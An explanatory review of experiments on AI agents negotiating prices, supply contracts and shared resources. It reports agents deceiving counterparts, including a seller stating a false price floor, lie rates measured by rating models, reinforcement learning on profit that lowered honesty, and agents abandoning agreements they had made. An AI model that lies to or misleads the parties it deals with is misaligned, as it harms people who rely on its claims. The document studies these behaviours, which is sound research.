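The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, each against a copy of itself. At least 97 per cent of the negotiations succeeded in every condition. The two sides split the gains roughly evenly when both knew everything, but when only one did, the less-informed side gained more with all five models.

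The language model GPT-5.2 also read the transcripts and rated the agents' honesty about their own limits and their credulity, each from 0 to 4. On the honesty scale, 0 means an outright lie, 1 means a misleading claim that stops short of a lie, and 2 means withholding information without misleading. On the credulity scale, 0 means ignoring or questioning all of the other side's claims, 2 means weighing them critically, and 4 means trusting them completely.

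| Model | Uninformed side | Its share of the gains | Honesty of the informed side | Credulity of the uninformed side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Buyer | 70% | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| | Seller | 68% | 1.02 | 2.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Buyer | 69% | 1.04 | 2.28 |
| | Seller | 64% | 1.01 | 2.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | Buyer | 66% | 1.20 | 2.25 |
| | Seller | 62% | 1.16 | 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | Buyer | 59% | 1.13 | 2.31 |
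| | Seller | 67% | 1.26 | 2.51 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Buyer | 58% | 1.25 | 2.48 |
| | Seller | 64% | 1.23 | 2.69 |

Economic models of bargaining usually predict that the informed side gains. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute the opposite result to the opening offers. A buyer that knows only the price range for rice might open at $1.38, near the bottom. If the seller's limit is $1.80, the seller could never accept that offer, but it still lowers the midpoint. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of trials, compared with only 5 to 7 per cent for fully informed pairs. Informed agents also made softer opening offers and conceded more, perhaps because they knew a deal was possible.

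Other evidence also suggests that a tough opening matters. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 price negotiations among five leading models. The most successful model, which won the largest share of the gains and reached agreement most often, opened far above cost and then conceded enough to close the deal.

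Miceli-Barone and colleagues then tested only one of their five models, GPT-5.2, without messages. An uninformed buyer's share of the gains fell from about 68 to 60 per cent, so it lost roughly half its advantage. An uninformed seller's share went from 57 to 56 per cent, well within chance. But the seller's advantage in this run was only about half as large as in the main experiment, so it had less to lose.

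The informed sellers didn't benefit from sending misleading messages. An informed GPT-5.2 seller kept about 32 per cent of the gains when both sides could talk and 40 per cent when neither could. This fits the prediction that unverifiable claims do little to raise a price, but the theory doesn't explain why the better-informed seller did worse with talking than without it.

### How honest the agents were

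Individual lies can still succeed. In one trial where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller could have sold a loaf of bread for as little as $1.32. It told the buyer it couldn't go below $2.30 and sold at that price, capturing about three quarters of the available gains. In another trial, a GPT-5.2 seller truthfully gave its limit for some bananas as $1.20 and sold them for $1.55, capturing 44 per cent of the gains.

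The honesty scores depend on the rater. A second rating model, GLM 5.2, also gave every model's informed agents an average score below 2. But for the two Claude models and GPT-5.2, it found outright lies in 10 to 25 per cent of its ratings, while GPT-5.2 as the rater found them in 4 to 7 per cent. One of the researchers rated 20 trials by hand and gave exactly the same score as GPT-5.2 only 27 per cent of the time. The finding that informed agents mislead is therefore better supported than any ranking of the models. The finding that uninformed agents are credulous is weaker, since GLM 5.2 rated uninformed buyers slightly below 2 in three of the five models.

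Training an agent to make money made it less honest. The researchers took a small model, Qwen3-8B, and used reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt a task many times and strengthens whatever earned a high reward. The reward was the agent's own share of the gains, and it took no account of honesty. They tried two training methods:

| | Trained buyer | Trained seller, milder method | Trained seller, harsher method |
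|---|---|---|---|
| Change in price, as a share of the gains | −0.45 | +0.35 | +0.47 |
| Change in its honesty score | −0.35 | −0.44 | −0.72 |

For buyers, the two methods gave almost the same result. Under the harsher method, the seller's average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyers lost money on average. The trained sellers also closed fewer deals, by 13 and 28 percentage points. When the researchers trained one model to play both sides, the pair wasted more of the possible gains than before.

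Training didn't make the agents eloquent. One trained seller wrote about a fair price that would benefit both sides while asking $7.00 for salt that was worth at most $6.17 to the buyer. Such messages still had an effect. Against a fully informed buyer, the harsher seller closed 63 per cent of its deals with messages and 2.5 per cent without them. The evidence for trained buyers is mixed. Against a seller that didn't know their limit, buyers trained with one method lost nearly all their advantage when they couldn't talk, while buyers trained with the other kept theirs.

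### Sharing wood, stone and gold

Talk had a far larger effect in an experiment where the agents had to coordinate their plans. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, gave two agents a shared stock of resources. Each agent has private projects, such as one that turns three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. The agents may send up to five messages each, then decide simultaneously what to buy. If their combined requests for any resource exceed the stock, both score nothing. Each game has four rounds.

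The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. They measured conflict by dividing the best joint score by the sum of what each agent could earn if it had the stock to itself. At a ratio of 1.0, both agents can have everything they want. At 0.5, two agents that could each earn 100 points alone can earn at most 100 between them.

| Best joint score, as a share of the two separate scores | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
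|---|---|---|---|
| Joint efficiency, silent | 18.0% | 29.0% | 56.8% |
| Joint efficiency, with messages | 63.2% | 75.3% | 87.2% |
| Rounds in which the agents did not ask for too much, silent | 21.8% | 33.0% | 61.5% |
| The same, with messages | 69.5% | 81.2% | 91.2% |

These gains don't measure the value of arguing, because the experiment compares communication with silence, and the silent agents can't make offers either. They choose knowing only what the other agent bought in earlier rounds, and when their goals conflict they overdraw the stock in nearly four rounds out of five. A proposal without any reason attached, such as "you take six stone and I take four", might prevent most of these overdrafts. Liang and Xu instead compared offers and messages with offers alone.

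Cheap talk theory can explain a large benefit here even when goals conflict, because both agents lose if they collide. Once they have agreed on a split that uses up the stone, neither gains by taking more, so the agreement needs no enforcement.

The agents nevertheless broke such agreements. A language model that read the transcripts found an abandoned agreement in 41.7 per cent of the rounds that ended in an overdraw. In some, an agent proposed a split, won the other's consent and then worked out a new purchase from scratch. Agents also tended to stick with a poor plan, repeating the same purchases 29 per cent of the time after a round that had gone tolerably but could have gone better.

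Pairs of agents that could exchange messages often missed solutions that each model could find alone. Yao's group kept only scenarios that every model had solved by itself in a single attempt, given all the information. Yet pairs of the same model reached the best joint score in only 33.0 per cent of rounds when goals conflicted and 70.2 per cent when they were fully compatible. One success doesn't show that a model would succeed every time, so unreliability may explain part of the gap. When goals conflict, an agent may also have good reason to refuse a plan that gives its partner most of the points. The failures with compatible goals are harder to explain this way, because both agents could have had everything they wanted.

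### When both sides can see everything

Perhaps the agents just failed to tell each other enough. To test this, Yao and colleagues ran 120 games in which the instructions showed each agent the other's projects before the conversation began. They used pairs of GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash:

| | Projects private | Projects visible to both |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with an overdraw | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Joint efficiency | 79.6% | 85.3% |
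| Rounds that reached the best joint score | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Equal splits that cost the pair points | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Improvable plans that the agents repeated | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Rounds with an abandoned agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |

With full information, the agents avoided collisions and lazy equal splits, but they did not find the best plan more often. They settled on an early plan and were twice as likely to repeat it when a better one existed. They broke agreements about as often as before.

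This is a problem for interest-based negotiation. Once the agents in the car-hire simulations knew a goal, they followed a fixed procedure to find a cheaper plan. Language models have no such procedure built in, so they may not look for a cheaper plan even when they know the goal.

The test covers one pair of moderate ability. Yao's group chose it to be demanding, calling it the weakest mixed pair when goals conflict, but in their own results Qwen 3.5 Flash did worse with Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 63.8 per cent efficiency against 74.0 for the chosen pair.

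### Why the results differ

The three experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Supply contract | Price of groceries | Shared resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agents must settle | A quantity and a payment | One price | Amounts of several resources |
| What the instructions disclose | Everything except the buyer's demand | One's own limit, and the other's limit or its range | One's own projects |
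| Are goals private? | No | No | Yes |
| What remains without messages | Numeric offers | Numeric offers | Only the final purchases |
| Main effect of messages | Slightly more agreements | A different split of the gains | Far fewer collisions |

When a buyer and seller negotiate only a price and a deal is always possible, any price between their limits realises the whole gain, so messages can do little except change how the gain is split. A supply contract also sets a quantity, but the best quantity depends on a single hidden fact that the buyer can reveal by naming a number. A number reveals much less when agents negotiate over several resources and have private projects. For example, a request for six stone doesn't show which project the stone is for or whether the agent could use wood instead.

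The number of issues and the privacy of goals probably both make talk more valuable, but no one has separated their effects from the effect of the shared-resource agents also losing their offers. A fair test would run that game in silence, with offers alone, and with offers and reasons. It would need software that distinguishes offers from other messages, a distinction that message standards such as A2A don't provide. Bergemann and colleagues built a system with separate commands for making an offer and sending a message, so a researcher could switch off one and leave the other.

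All three comparisons also paired each model with a copy of itself, which can give misleading results. Qwen3-Max buyers took 91 per cent of the profit from Qwen3-Max sellers but only 61 per cent from Gemini-3-Pro sellers, because Qwen3-Max concedes unusually easily when it sells. In the shared-resource game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini achieved 79.8 per cent efficiency together when goals conflicted, while neither reached 70 per cent with its own copy. Nobody has yet measured what messages add between different models, the usual pairing when two firms buy their agents separately.

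### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent that learns the other side's priorities should be able to concede terms of little value to itself and ask for something valuable in return. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues tested this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (May 2026) with agents that negotiate the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. In some conditions, they gave one or both agents a ranked summary of the other's priorities. They used Qwen3-235B-A22B and repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1.

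The scores below run from 0, the worst acceptable contract, to 1, the agent's ideal. Each row covers 100 negotiations with Qwen:

| Who knows the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informed buyers gained almost nothing, and informed sellers did worse than uninformed ones. The scores appear to cover only negotiations that ended in agreement. If failed negotiations count as 0, the buyer's gain from facing an informed seller disappears and the seller's loss grows from 0.04 to 0.07.

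Cosentino and colleagues examined the reasoning the models wrote before each offer and found that informed buyers had correctly identified most of the seller's priorities by the middle of the negotiation. But when an agent moved towards what it thought the other side wanted, it seldom gained on its own priorities in the same offer. Sellers gave up their preferred car model or interior without getting a higher price in return. The final price depended heavily on the first price either side mentioned and only weakly on how much the agents cared about price.

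The researchers then required each agent, before every offer, to name something it would concede and something it wanted in return. This made the offers look more like trades, but the contracts were no more efficient. Among informed agents, the share of failed negotiations rose from 13 to 20 per cent. Heuristic agents can find such trades by calculation. A designer could give a language model a tool that does the same calculation and have the model explain the result.

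### Warmth, and a confidential go-between

Messages may also work through their tone. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an open competition in which people wrote and refined instructions for negotiating agents. It covers about 120,000 negotiations and reports that warmth, dominance and planning all mattered to how well agents performed. According to Liang and Xu, the 2026 account by Vaccaro and colleagues covers 182,812 negotiations and 286 people who wrote instructions. Warmth is not an argument, since it gives the other side no reason to accept, so an agent that does better with messages may owe some of its success to being pleasant.

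A buyer has reason to hide an urgent deadline while the price is still being negotiated, whatever the tone of the negotiation. That reason disappears once the buyer and seller have signed, because revealing the deadline can no longer raise the price. Revealing it then may also help them find better terms.

Yang and Nyarko tested this idea on 344 people, who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. After each pair agreed, a language model, GPT-4.1, interviewed both people separately in confidence and proposed a revised contract. The revision replaced the original only if both accepted it, which happened in 87 per cent of cases. The revisions rarely changed the price and mostly added terms that the pairs had not thought to include. An earlier system calculated improvements from preferences that people had stated before the negotiation. Only 21 of the 163 pairs with an inefficient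 deal in that system improved it.

People who had the go-between rated their final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who didn't. The comparison group had no interview and no second proposal, so some of the difference may come from the extra attention rather than the new terms.
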